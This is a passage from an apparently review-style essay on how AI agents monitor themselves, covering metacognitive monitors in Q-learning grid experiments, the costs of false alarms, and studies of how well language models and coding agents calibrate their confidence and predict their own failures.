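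Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, where the length of the attempt does not help predict success. AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training the agent only to state its confidence in the right format produced no clear improvement. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

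Before training, the agent stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of each of the 64 tasks checked. After training, the confidence it stated at the first step helped to separate the tasks it would complete from those it would not. But when it attempted the same task several times, training did not make it better at telling the successful attempts from the failures. An operator could therefore use its confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to notice that an attempt at a manageable task had gone wrong. A check for forward progress can detect a stalled attempt, but not a task that is too hard.

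The training method partly explains the result. The agent attempted each task six times per round. When all six attempts failed, training lowered its confidence at every step of every attempt, which taught it about the task but nothing about what distinguishes a good attempt. Hathidara concludes that agents need training that contrasts successful and failed attempts at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent became better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full game.

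## Do designed monitors catch failures their designers did not foresee?

The Metacognitive Loop is a monitor meant to help with problems nobody had listed in advance. Anderson and colleagues tested the idea on small learning agents. They let each agent master a simple world, changed that world without warning, and measured how well the agent recovered with and without a monitor.

### A world that changes without warning

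The agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how good each move is in each situation. Their world was a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. The agent could move in four directions, and after collecting a reward it started again from a random square. Each move updated one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

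Q(s, a) is the entry for making move a in square s, r is any reward the agent receives, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best move from the next square. The learning rate α, set to 0.5, controls how far one experience shifts the entry. The discount γ, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an entry stands at 8, the move brings no reward, and the best next entry is 10. The new value is 8 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 8) = 8.5. Repeated updates gradually spread the value of a reward through the table, until the agent has a good direction to follow from every square. These directions are its policy. The agent made 5% of its moves at random so that it kept exploring.

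Each run began with 10,000 moves, enough for the agent to learn a very good policy. Then the rewards changed abruptly and the agent made another 10,000 moves. The rewards might go from 25 and 5 to 5 and 25, or from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10. The researchers tried 22 changes and ran each one 20 times. An agent's score was its average reward per move after the change, divided by the best possible average under the new rewards.

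A Q-learner can recover without a monitor, because it never stops learning. But the old entries keep sending it towards a corner that may no longer be worth visiting. To find out how much the size of a change mattered, Anderson and colleagues estimated it with a formula:

size = T/16 + 3V₊ + V₋

T is the number of squares, out of 64, where the best direction has changed. V₊ is 1 if a negative reward has become positive, and V₋ is 1 if a positive reward has become negative. Swapping 10 and −10 is therefore a change of size 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping 19 and 21 is a change of size 0, because the best directions stay the same. The unmonitored agent did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85.

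V₊ has the most weight because the agent has learned to avoid a corner with a negative reward and can discover only by accident that the reward has become positive. Even next to the corner, it has a 1-in-80 chance of stepping into it (a 5% chance of moving at random, then a one-in-four chance of picking the right direction). Its policy also keeps it away from that part of the grid.

### From three strikes to a decision tree

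Anderson and colleagues started with the simplest monitor they could think of. If the agent missed an expected reward three times in a row, the monitor threw out the policy and the agent started learning again from nothing. They then built more elaborate versions, which all waited for three anomalies before responding.

| Version | What counts as an anomaly | Response | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
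| No monitor | – | – | 0.530 |
| Simple | The expected reward does not arrive | Discard the policy | 0.545 |
| Sensitive | An unexpected reward, a wait three times as long as expected, or average reward down to 85% of the expected level | Discard the policy | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | As for the sensitive monitor | Move at random 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | As for the sensitive monitor | The same, but falling steadily from 80% to 5% | 0.526 |
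| Sophisticated | Much the same, but with a severity score for each anomaly | Discard the policy or explore more, depending on the total | 0.567 |

The sophisticated monitor used a decision tree to score the severity of each anomaly. A long wait or a fall below 80% of expected performance scored 2, a reward that changed sign scored 2 or 4, a steep drop in a valuable reward scored 3, and other surprises scored 1. If the scores of three anomalies added up to more than 7, the monitor discarded the policy. Otherwise it raised the share of random moves by 10 percentage points for each point of the total, so three minor surprises would raise it from 5% to 35%. The share then fell back over 2,000 moves. After each response, the monitor waited another 2,000 moves before responding again, so the remedy had time to work.

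The three monitors that could discard the policy all did slightly better on average than no monitor. The best one raised the score by about 7%, and the simple and sensitive monitors were practically level.

Extra exploration by itself lowered the overall average, but this depends on when the measurement stops. In the last 2,000 moves of each run, the agents with steady and decaying exploration scored 0.70 and 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the sensitive monitor and 0.60 for no monitor. The exploring agents lost rewards early on, then benefited from knowing the new world better. Anderson and colleagues expected this advantage to show in the overall average if the runs were longer.

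### Large changes, small changes and changes nobody noticed

The main finding, which the averages don't show, is that monitoring helped more after larger changes. For the simple monitor, the correlation between the size of the change and the ratio of monitored to unmonitored performance was 0.79. The monitored agent did far better than the unmonitored one after the swap of 10 and −10, but worse after the swap of 19 and 21. In the second case, the monitor correctly detected that the rewards had changed, but the old policy was still a good one, and the agent lost rewards while it learned a new policy from scratch.

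The sensitive monitor reacted faster to large changes. It also reacted to minor fluctuations unrelated to the experiment, and in some runs the agent went through three or four policies.

The sophisticated monitor did at least as well as no monitor after every change, but it did worse than the sensitive monitor after some of the largest changes. It estimated severity from the agent's experience, and the agent had little experience of corners it avoided. The monitor therefore sometimes rated a serious change as mild and only increased exploration when it should have discarded the policy.

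Avoidance also delayed the simple monitor, which needed three disappointments in a row. When a corner's reward changed from positive to negative, the agent learned to avoid that corner after at most two visits and returned only by chance, so the third disappointment could take a long time to occur.

Avoidance can also completely hide an improvement, as long as the agent's usual rewards keep arriving. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a monitor could respond to an anomaly by sending the agent to squares it has neglected. They did not test this, and it would not catch these missed improvements, because the monitor would send the agent there only after an alarm, which a hidden improvement doesn't trigger.

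The simple monitor provides the best evidence about unforeseen failures. Its rule does not specify which reward might change, or how, yet it helped with most of the larger changes. The sophisticated monitor scored higher but is weaker evidence, because the researchers designed it after seeing where the earlier monitors fell short, gave it specific rules for rewards that change sign, and tested it on the same 22 changes. A test of unforeseen failures would have needed changes that played no part in the design, such as a new wall across the grid or a move that no longer worked.

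Anderson and colleagues argue that choosing such a simple world made it harder to show the benefit of a monitor, because they expected recovery to be more difficult in a complex world and a monitor to be more necessary. They may be right, but the simple world also made monitoring easier, because the agent received an exact number every time it reached a reward and could compare it with the number it expected. An agent that writes a report or repairs a program may get no such number until long after it has finished.

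### When a monitor is worth having

A monitor can miss real problems and raise false alarms, and the response to a false alarm usually costs something. Anderson and colleagues state when a monitor improves performance overall:

D × V > F × I

D is the number of true detections, and V is the average value of responding to one. F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average loss from an unnecessary response. Both V and I are measured as the difference between the agent's performance with the response and what it would have been without it.

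A hypothetical agent runs for 10,000 steps and fails on 100 of them. Its monitor catches 80 of the failures and raises false alarms on 2% of the other 9,900 steps, or 198 steps. If each catch is worth 10 units, the catches are worth 800 units in total.

| Cost of a false alarm | Value of catches | Total cost of false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 198 | +602 |
| 5 | 800 | 990 | −190 |

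The monitor is worth using at a cost of 1 but not at 5, and the break-even point is about 4. Discarding a policy is a high-cost response, which helps explain why the sophisticated monitor benefited from reserving it for serious cases.

The result also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose it fails 10 times instead of 100, and the monitor is as accurate as before. The monitor now catches 8 failures, for a benefit of 80 units, and raises about 200 false alarms. Even if each false alarm does only 1 unit of harm, the monitor does more harm than good. With these figures, the benefit equals the harm at about 25 failures in 10,000 steps, so making an agent more reliable may mean that a previously useful monitor is no longer worth using.

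The inequality is hard to apply to unforeseen failures because it requires a known frequency and value for each kind of disturbance, and both are unknown for a failure nobody has thought of. An engineer can check afterwards whether the monitor was a net benefit, but cannot calculate this beforehand. The inequality also omits the 20 missed failures, because an unmonitored agent would have suffered them too, so a monitor can satisfy it and still miss a failure that destroys the agent.

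The inequality also leaves out the cost of running the monitor. Anderson and colleagues propose to include it by dividing performance by the resources used and multiplying by the relative value of the two. But the multiplier is the same for both systems, so their ranking stays the same however cheap computing becomes. It is better to subtract the cost of computing from the value of the performance. In their example, a unit of performance is worth $1.00 and a unit of computing costs $0.10. An unmonitored system that produces 1 unit of performance with 1 unit of computing earns $0.90, and a monitored system that produces 2 units with 10 earns $1.00. The monitor is just worth having, although the system produces much less per unit of computing. In the grid experiments, the cost of running the monitor was close to zero.

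### The evidence from other architectures

For their review, Nolte and colleagues searched 16 databases and found 101 reports on 35 architectures that record and use their own reasoning (the counts vary slightly within the review). The reports included a quantitative ablation test of that ability for only about 17% of the architectures, or six systems: ACT-R, CARINA, Meta-AQUA, MIDCA, BICA (a family of architectures modelled on the brain), and a system that reasons from past cases. For at least half of the architectures, the reviewers found no information on evaluation.

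In five of the six, the complete system consistently outperformed simpler versions of itself. The most striking figures are for CARINA. *Metamemory for Information Retrieval from Long-term Memory in Artificial Cognitive Systems*, by Caro, Josyula and Jimenez (2013), describes its memory monitoring. According to Nolte and colleagues, the experiments used a tutoring program based on CARINA and made more of its resources unavailable with each session. In one comparison, 98% of the program's retrievals were valid with memory-event monitoring switched on, and 71% with it switched off.

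That is a large improvement, and since the two versions differed only in the monitoring, it is good evidence that monitoring caused it. But the researchers chose the failure, and they had built the program to adapt when retrieval failed. The experiment shows that a monitor can handle the kind of failure it was designed for very well. The same is true of the MIDCA garden, where the researchers planted the fault in the agent's model, and of Meta-AQUA's stories, where they had written the failure patterns.

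The result for ACT-R was mixed. Reitter and Lebiere, in *Social Cognition* (2012), examined how agents cope with a changing environment when they forget old information and filter what they pass on to one another. Nolte and colleagues describe an ACT-R agent from this study that remembered its past actions, the strategy behind each one and how well it had worked, and averaged over the times it had used the same strategy. Using these memories generally made the agent worse at a problem-solving task, and helped only when the researchers randomised the problem or made it smaller. The advantage on randomised problems resembles the pattern in the grid, where monitoring was most useful after the world had changed a lot, but the advantage on smaller problems does not obviously fit.

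Some monitors cannot be tested by ablation because the system does not work without them. For example, SCADS models how four- and five-year-olds discover ways to add numbers. In 5% of its runs, its meta-level rearranges the steps of an addition strategy and keeps the new version if it proves consistently more efficient. Without the meta-level, the object level could still add but could not discover new strategies, which is the purpose of the model. Nolte and colleagues suggest comparing how efficiently SCADS adds with and without its meta-level, but the published results do not allow this. They add that the object level alone might do better than an untrained complete system, since many random rearrangements probably give wrong answers. Even if such a system works well, nobody can say how much its monitoring contributes.

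The review found no study that compared one architecture with another, so we can't tell whether MIDCA's traces work better than CARINA's profiles or a simpler method. Almost all the tests took place in games, simulations, puzzles, arithmetic or short stories. Only one experiment took place in the real world, with a robot that played games about as difficult as tic-tac-toe.

These tests show that monitoring can improve an agent's performance in a small world its builders know well, but they barely address unforeseen failures. To test those, someone other than the builders would have to choose the failures and keep them secret until the system was finished. Nolte and colleagues call for shared challenges that test skills such as self-correction, and mention RoboCup, an international robotics competition, as a possible venue. The organisers of such a challenge could choose the failures.

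### Where the brittleness went

Designers who attach a monitor no longer have to predict every failure, but they have to supply lists of expectations, possible causes and responses. The original agent's brittleness may reappear in these lists.

Specifying what should happen is more practical than listing possible failures, because an agent can fail in countless ways but a designer can often describe success in a few words, such as "the vehicle moves forward" or "the reward arrives". Perlis and Cox give the example of simulated search-and-rescue robots whose monitor reacts when the number of collisions rises. It then changes the distance the robots keep from obstacles, their speed and the time they spend planning a path. Dim light, a slippery floor or a worn sensor might cause more collisions, and the designers need not have foreseen any of these causes, but they did have to think of counting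 collisions. A monitor that only counts collisions would miss the failure of a robot that rescued nobody because it never entered the rubble.

Perlis and Cox report that the Loop improved every system they added it to, but they give no figures. An engineer who adds the Loop to a new system can reuse the program but still has to fill in the lists, as the team did for dialogue.

An agent can learn some of its expectations. Nolte and colleagues describe a 2002 system by Kennedy and Sloman that observes its own reasoning during a training period and records which events occur in every cycle. If one of these events later fails to occur, the system treats this as an anomaly, identifies the rule that should have produced the event, and restores the rule from a backup. The designers don't have to list the ways a rule might be damaged, but they do have to provide the backup, and "normal" means whatever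 happened during training. A later version also monitors for unfamiliar activity, but reacts only if performance falls as well, for example if the system's energy drops below the lowest level seen in training. This should reduce false alarms about harmless new events, but the system also ignores harmful ones until performance falls.

The list of causes is the most brittle of the three, because a missing cause can lead to a confident but wrong diagnosis, as with the vehicle on the gravel berm, while a missing expectation leaves the agent no worse off than before. The sophisticated monitor in the grid had no list of causes, but it had to judge how severe a change was. When it made mistakes after large changes, it had already detected the change but misjudged it.

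A designed monitor's numerical settings can also make it brittle. The grid monitors depended on three strikes, a wait three times as long as expected, 85% or 80% of normal performance, a severity total of 7 and a pause of 2,000 moves. Anderson and colleagues chose these figures for a world that changed once. If the world changed every 1,000 moves, the sophisticated monitor would spend much of its time waiting for its last remedy to work and would not respond to the next change in the meantime. Someone would have to set all these numbers again for a new host.

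The grid experiments and the review therefore partly support the claim that monitors reduce brittleness. A monitor with a general expectation can detect failures that nobody foresaw if they affect something it measures. Choosing a suitable response still depends largely on what the designers anticipated.

### Help without a diagnosis

Defenders of the Loop can reply that this asks too much of a monitor, because an agent can stop safely and call for help without diagnosing the failure. Such an agent needs only one or two responses and no list of causes.

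The reply is strongest for what Anderson and colleagues call barrier perturbations, which block all further progress on a task. For example, when the dialogue system Alfred met the unknown word "Metro", it could not carry out the order, so asking the user had little downside and doing nothing would not have helped. The agent can also be certain that the barrier exists, and false alarms are rare. None of the changes in the grid were barriers, because a Q-learner could always carry on and would eventually adapt. The experiments may therefore understate the value of monitoring for agents that get completely stuck, and for agents with fixed policies, which do not adapt by themselves and so keep failing until something intervenes.

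Metacat, the analogy-solving program, shows that an agent can also stop sensibly without diagnosing why its ideas are wrong. Its predecessor, Copycat, could try the same wrong answer over and over. Metacat detects the repetition and temporarily suppresses the ideas behind it so that it can try others. If it has to do this too often without making progress, it gives up.

Recovery often requires more. Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues (2019) point out that different failures may call for different strategies. If an agent cannot find something in short-term memory, it may need a slower, deeper search of long-term memory. If it is making too little progress towards its goals, it may need a new plan or different priorities. An agent will waste time if it searches memory deeply when the problem is slow progress, and it may abandon a good plan if it replans whenever it forgets something. The simple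 monitor in the grid made this kind of mistake when it treated every surprise as a reason to start again.

An agent that asks a person for help doesn't have to choose a remedy itself, but someone has to answer. In the invented case, the monitor raises 278 alarms in 10,000 steps, or about one every 36 steps, and only 29% are genuine. If the agent stops and calls its operator each time, the operator will spend most of their effort on false alarms and may start to ignore all alarms, including genuine ones. This approach may work even if the designers did not foresee the failure, but they need to know how often the monitor will raise an alarm, how long the agent can safely wait, and whether an operator will be available.

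## Do trained models know when they will fail on unfamiliar tasks?

A designed monitor misses whatever its designers left off its lists. A model that learned to judge itself has no lists to inspect, so researchers have to find its blind spots by testing it, preferably on tasks unlike those in training. In the training experiments, calibration rewards made models less overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but left one model barely able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

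### Words, probabilities and activations

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its words, its output probabilities or its internal activations. The words are the stated confidence, such as "90%". The output probabilities come from the way a language model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes how likely every possible token is to come next. A common summary is perplexity. For an answer whose n tokens had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

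perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

A model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a perplexity of 1.41. The measure is imperfect because a model may spread probability across several phrasings of a fact it has learned well. An engineer trains a probe to read the model's activations.

In small models, stated confidence is often a worse guide to whether an answer is right than probes or output probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports earlier results for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. On the same questions, probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, and the spread of the output probabilities also did much better than stated confidence.

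*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities. The worst cases were questions where the model expressed high confidence even though its probabilities were spread over several answers. Prompt wording also mattered. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment dataset, so a monitor that relied on stated confidence would have had almost no data to use.

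Reasoning models have the same weakness. On four sets of factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that their stated confidence was too high, while a simple probe at the start of the answer was well calibrated. The paper cites a possible explanation from Kumaran, who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit its answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, stated confidence mostly reflects a decision to commit to the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) concludes that, for the models and task it examined, stated confidence depends on whether the output looks plausible and not on how the reasoning went. Its probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input.

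Probes can remain better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities on unfamiliar material. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of a forecasting model. On familiar kinds of question, the calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two unfamiliar sources, Sky Sports and Al Jazeera. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of the stated probabilities was only 0.587.

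Other results are less favourable to probes. Damani and colleagues' probe barely beat chance on unfamiliar questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which truthfulness signals in the activations generalised poorly across datasets. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for a calibrated confidence measure.

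Probes may also be least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where an operator most needs them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) sorted a model's failures by type and counted a failure as missed if the probe still gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being correct. The probe missed failures caused by gaps in the model's abilities more often than near misses. Unfamiliar tasks are more likely than familiar ones to expose such gaps.

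A model can also score highly by recognising hard questions rather than noticing that an answer has gone wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined these abilities separately. After adjusting for question difficulty, it found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions. But they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. By contrast, training taught Hathidara's agents to recognise hard tasks but not failing attempts.

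### Judging a combination of skills

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), the broadest test of self-knowledge in this literature, evaluated 16 models from eight developers. Most were open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a leading proprietary model. Wang used 5,000 questions in eight subject areas and looked for signs of confidence in five kinds of behaviour: betting 1 to 10 points on an answer, declining to answer, choosing between an easy and a hard question, passing the question to a tool or a person, and hedging in ordinary prose. Each kind of test started in a fresh conversation.

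The benchmark has four levels:

- *Self-knowledge:* can the model estimate its chance of being right in a single subject?
- *Transfer:* does it apply this knowledge to a task that needs the same skill without naming it?
- *Combination:* can it predict how it will do on a task that needs two skills?
- *Self-regulation:* does it change its behaviour to suit what it knows about itself?

At the level of self-knowledge, calibration errors ranged from 0.083 to 0.526. The average Brier score was 0.315, worse than the 0.25 a model would have scored by always stating 50%. The calibration errors are better evidence of overconfidence than the MIRROR gap, which Wang also cites because it was positive for every model. The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it cannot be negative, and it does not include the size of the bets.

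A model that is bad at arithmetic should be less confident about a legal question that turns out to involve a calculation. Wang found only a weak correlation between each model's accuracy in a subject and its signs of confidence on tasks that relied on that subject in a way that wasn't obvious. Across 11 models, the average strength of this correlation was between 0.019 and 0.175, where 1 would be a perfect match.

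For combined skills, Wang defines the compositional calibration error as the average of this difference over all tasks:

|predicted − actual accuracy on the combined task| − |predicted − actual accuracy on the main skill alone|

Suppose a model predicts it will get 80% of combined tasks right but gets 30%, an error of 0.50. On the main skill alone, it predicts 70% and gets 60%, an error of 0.10. Its compositional error is the difference between the two errors, 0.40. In Wang's first test, which had about 25 tasks, compositional error ranged from 0.500 to 0.943 across 15 models. In a larger test of 112 tasks covering every pair of subjects, it ranged from 0.434 to 0.758 across 16 models.

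These figures may exaggerate the problem. If each combined task has a single right-or-wrong result, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an error, because a correct forecast of 60% differs from the result, scored as 0 or 1, by 0.48 on average. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy avoids this difficulty and still shows overconfidence. In the larger test, every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%. Two independent steps that each have a 70% chance of success have only a 49% chance of both succeeding, and the models do not seem to have allowed enough for this. The problem should be common among agents, because most of their tasks combine several skills.

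Feedback did little to correct the models. Wang told them that they had done well or badly in one subject, then checked whether they bet differently on related questions than on unrelated ones. Three models showed no difference. In another test at the last level, models often failed to act on what they knew about their weak subjects.

### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Questions with short answers are a limited guide to agents, which may work for hours before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) assigned 100 software repair tasks to agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent using the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw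 the first agent's progress. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished repair, with either a neutral request to judge it or instructions to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
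| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the forecasts were far too high, and none separated successes from failures well. The agents did slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. With 100 tasks, the difference for each model could be due to chance, but it went the same way for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first forecast was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of the setting. The reviewer raised it to 82% after reading a neat-looking repair, but the repair failed.

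The models' confidence fell about as much during successful attempts as during failed ones, so the drop is not good evidence that they noticed trouble. Claude's average forecast of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. Claude's forecast fell in 97% of attempts, so an operator who stopped it whenever its forecast fell would have stopped nearly every attempt.

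Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It lowered GPT's forecasts for good and bad repairs almost equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from each forecast would have achieved as much. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's forecasts more for failed repairs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. One reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change meant to add a missing field to a library catalogue's search. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the repair 25%. It found the problem by examining the code more thoroughly, which a prompt can encourage without new training.

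### When confidence becomes informative

Agents that search for information can assess themselves much better, but only at their last step. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on hard research questions. At every step, the agent stated its confidence and the researchers recorded its token probabilities. They used open models because closed ones do not provide the full probabilities.

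At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for the best measure based on token probabilities. This reverses the ranking in the small models. By then the agent has read its sources and can consider what it found, whereas a token probability reflects the choice of a single word or part of a word. Li and colleagues did not test probes of the agent's activations, which might have done better still.

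Halfway through an attempt, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals did not help. The researchers attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average attempt had more than eight. For example, one agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its early confidence, which fell from 70% to 55%, was about searches that it later abandoned. Its confidence then jumped to 85% when it opened the page on Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer.

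Research questions may also be easier to judge than software repairs. The agent can look up whether a candidate answer matches the clues about the school, the laureate and the embassy, whereas a repair can look right and still fail a test that the agent has never seen.

### The strongest models and hidden tests

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 14 current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agent can usually test its work on some cases, but its final score depends on hidden cases. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting design, and 100 is an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

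After each attempt, the same model read the log and forecast the attempt's hidden score. All 14 models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. The smallest average error was 13 points, for Beam 1.0, and the largest was 40, for Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time but did so only 55% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, the score was below the range.

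Most of the error in the models' forecasts came from the unfamiliar cases. On average, their work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on cases they could test, but they expected a drop of only 5.5 points. On 14 tasks, the models closely predicted their scores on the cases they could test, but expected a drop of 7 points on the hidden ones when the actual drop was 20. On two tasks that required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions, the models forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33.

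Their forecasts were better for comparing attempts. Using forecasts to choose among eight attempts achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought, while using scores on the visible cases achieved 50%. An agent might therefore correctly choose the better of two designs but misjudge whether either is good enough to use.

In half of the attempts, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, but the forecasts for these attempts were just as inflated as those for the other attempts. Cole and colleagues also gave agents an extra hour on some finished designs and told them to compare every change with the existing version. The agents became more cautious and kept the original more often, but their scores did not improve. The researchers examined failures on seven tasks and found that the main cause in five was that the agent had not tested its work on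 cases like the hidden ones. For example, one agent sped up the practice programs it had received instead of the interpreter that runs all programs.

This resembles the problem with designed monitors, because the tests an agent writes for itself also miss some of the things that might go wrong. The benchmark probably overstates how often these gaps matter in ordinary work, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well. It is still good evidence that the strongest models do not reliably allow for conditions they have not tested.

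### A preference for their own work

Models may also overrate work because it is their own. An agent that does this has little reason to revise a mediocre report or ask for help with it. That would matter in ordinary jobs, where models' work can still fall short. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

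The evidence that models favour their own work is mixed, and the cause of any such preference is uncertain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models favour their own judgements even after researchers account for quality, but that they may prefer what is familiar or write in a style they already rate highly. A model that cannot do a task well may also be unable to recognise a better attempt, whoever made it. Kaddour and colleagues tested for favouritism on 25 software repairs. GPT rated its own repairs' chance of success 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models overestimated the chance of success for both sets, so favouritism cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence.

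### What a model can detect inside itself

Learned self-monitoring would have a special advantage if a model had privileged access to its own workings, meaning it could report something about them that an outsider could not infer from its text. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable layer and injection strength. Kaddour and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a limited but functional awareness of internal states.

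Noticing a planted concept is different from noticing a mistake. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which comes closer to studying self-assessment, found that activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. The model's stated confidence therefore draws on more than how fluently it produced the answer. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found no sign that Gemma's decisions to abstain used any information about correctness beyond its confidence. A model may have access to its own confidence without having any special access to whether its answer is right.

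### Are the gaps closing, and can anyone list them?

None of these studies gave the same test to successive generations of leading models, so the evidence for a trend is thin. In early 2026, Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. In November, Cole and colleagues found an average error of 21 points in newer models. The numbers are not comparable, because models forecast whether a repair would pass in one study and a score on a continuous scale in the other.

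Comparisons within studies offer little evidence that bigger or newer models will solve the problem by themselves. In Wang's first test of combined skills, the error in the Llama 3.1 family fell from 0.81 at 8 billion parameters to 0.55 at 70 billion and 0.50 at 405 billion. But the newer Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, had an error of 0.80. In Li and colleagues' study, the largest model had the least informative final confidence on two of the three benchmarks. Models have become far more capable, but people also give them longer and less familiar tasks, where earlier evidence about their self-knowledge may not apply.

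The gaps in learned self-monitoring are harder to list than those in a designed monitor. An engineer can read a designed monitor's expectations and work out what they leave out. Tests of a trained model support only broad warnings that its self-monitoring may be less reliable when a task combines skills, when an attempt is still under way, or when the work will face conditions the agent has not tested. These warnings do not identify which tasks will fail, and they may change with the model or even the wording of the prompt. The learned monitor can still catch a false date that no designer could have written a rule for. To find out what it misses, engineers have to retest it whenever the model changes, using cases that neither they nor the agent used to develop the work.

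## Does the monitoring signal change what the agent does?

A monitor can correctly detect a failure without changing what the agent does. The Metacognitive Loop avoided this problem with a hand-built connection that made the host agent carry out whatever response the Loop selected. An agent that learns its own behaviour, however, may learn to ignore the monitor's output.

### Three modules that an agent ignored

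*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) showed how this can happen in a small reinforcement-learning agent. The agent moved left or right around a ring-shaped world with five sources of food and two predators. It gained 1 point for eating and lost 5 when a predator caught it. Xie measured each agent's performance by food items eaten per death.

The agent had three self-monitoring modules:

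- A metacognition module produced a confidence level, a measure of surprise, and weights for the fast, medium and slow parts of the agent's network.
- A self-model predicted the agent's own internal state five steps ahead.
- A duration module estimated how eventful each moment was and adjusted how steeply training discounted later rewards.

The modules' outputs reached the agent as extra inputs alongside its observations, so it could have learned to use them. Across 20 random seeds, two training lengths and several versions of the world, the agent never did significantly better than one without the modules. In one run that Xie examined closely, confidence stayed near 0.47 for 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Surprise levelled off within about 200 steps and did not change even when the agent died.

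Xie then shifted the confidence signal by 0.5, far more than it had varied on its own. The agent's probabilities of choosing each move stayed almost exactly the same. Xie argues that the agent lost nothing by ignoring the modules because they calculated their outputs from the network's internal state, which the agent could already use directly.

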